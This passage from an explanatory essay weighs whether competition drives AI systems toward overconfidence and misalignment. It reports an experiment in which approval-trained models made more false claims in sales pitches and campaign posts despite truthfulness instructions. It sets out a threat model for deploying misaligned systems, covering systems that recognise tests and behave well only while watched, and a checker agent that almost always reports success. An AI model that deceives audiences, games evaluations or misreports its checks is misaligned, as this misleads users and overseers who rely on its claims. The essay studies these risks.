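| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
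| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, bringing the total to ten combinations of model and behaviour. Nine of the ten got worse, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation in social media posts, which fell by over a quarter.

Some of the false statements resemble overprecision, because the trained model replaced something vague or unknown with a definite claim. An article about a bombing said that at least 78 people had died, and the model wrote that the bomb had killed 80. In a pitch for a watch case, the model wrote that the case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

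Deception rose with training, but the evidence that it wins customers is weaker. With the simpler version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The false claims may therefore be partly a side effect of the training rather than something the audience rewarded. Training another copy of the model on the losing messages would help distinguish the two explanations.

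The audience was also artificial. El and Zou ran only one comparison with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of cases. This confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason.

The two papers can be reconciled because they study different kinds of buyer. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, competition helps a user who rewards results, while in El and Zou's experiment, competition makes messages somewhat less truthful when the audience rewards messages whose truth it can't check. Real AI markets contain both kinds of buyer. A bank that tests a coding system on its own software is closer to the user in the theorem, and a voter reading an AI-written post is closer to the audience in the experiment.

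### From overconfidence to dangerous deployment

An overconfident AI system can do serious harm without any harmful goal. If a hospital lets a system set drug doses because it always sounds sure, patients may die of its honest mistakes. Some people worry about something worse, which is that competition will lead companies to release dangerously misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Overconfidence is a fault in what a system claims, not in what it is trying to achieve. To get from one to the other, the market argument needs at least four more premises:

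1. Some developer builds a system that has dangerous goals and is capable enough to pursue them.
2. Testing does not reveal those goals.
3. Nobody can stop or correct the system after release before it does irreversible harm.
4. The people who decide on the release accept the system's apparent safety, or gain from releasing it anyway.

Evidence about human experts doesn't support the premise that someone will build an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. A pundit can be overconfident without having bad intentions, and a market that rewards his confidence doesn't give him any. El and Zou's results are slightly more relevant, because training for approval made models less truthful despite instructions to be truthful. But making a few more false claims about watch cases is very different from pursuing an independent goal. Supporting the premise would require evidence about how training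 shapes goals, which studies of markets can't provide.

The market evidence is more useful for judging whether tests would reveal the problem. Ordinary overconfidence causes repeated errors, so it becomes apparent with use. A dangerous goal might become apparent only once, like the disaster that ruins Oz's hedge fund after years of excellent returns. Suppose a system fails catastrophically on one task in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without such a failure, and a developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

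A developer can run 30,000 tests, whereas Oz's clients couldn't wait 30,000 years. But no number of tests is enough if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Foster and Young concluded that clients must look at what a fund holds as well as what it earns. The equivalent for AI would be to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. This premise is therefore plausible for systems that can tell when they are being tested, and much less so for the rest.

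Whether a developer can correct a system after release depends on how it supplies the system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, which nobody can do with an overconfident profession. A developer can't recall an open model, such as the two that El and Zou trained, because anyone can download a copy. Even a model on the company's own computers might do irreversible harm before anybody noticed. Market penalties like those that eventually catch a bad fund manager would come too late to prevent that harm.

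The precedent of human experts is most relevant to the decision to release an AI system, though not in the way the market argument suggests. Developers know far more about their systems than customers do, so they are less likely to mistake confidence for safety. But brokerages could also judge how accurate their stock analysts were, and they still promoted optimists because optimism brought in business. A developer may understand a risk and accept it because most of the harm would fall on others.

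Suppose a company worth $100 billion can gain $5 billion by releasing a system now, and there is a 1% chance that the system will cause $10 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion and releasing the system is profitable, but the expected loss to everyone is $100 billion. This problem would exist even if every buyer and every AI system were perfectly calibrated. Regulation, legal liability and the consciences of the company's staff can all change the calculation.

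Overconfidence matters most directly if developers become the buyers of advice and ask AI systems whether other AI systems are safe. Collina and colleagues note that developers already make limited use of AI models to help train other models. A checker that almost always reports success, as the coding agent in the company's business software did, could approve a dangerous system without having a dangerous goal. The developer can measure the checker's calibration by giving it systems with planted faults, but this will show only how well it finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.
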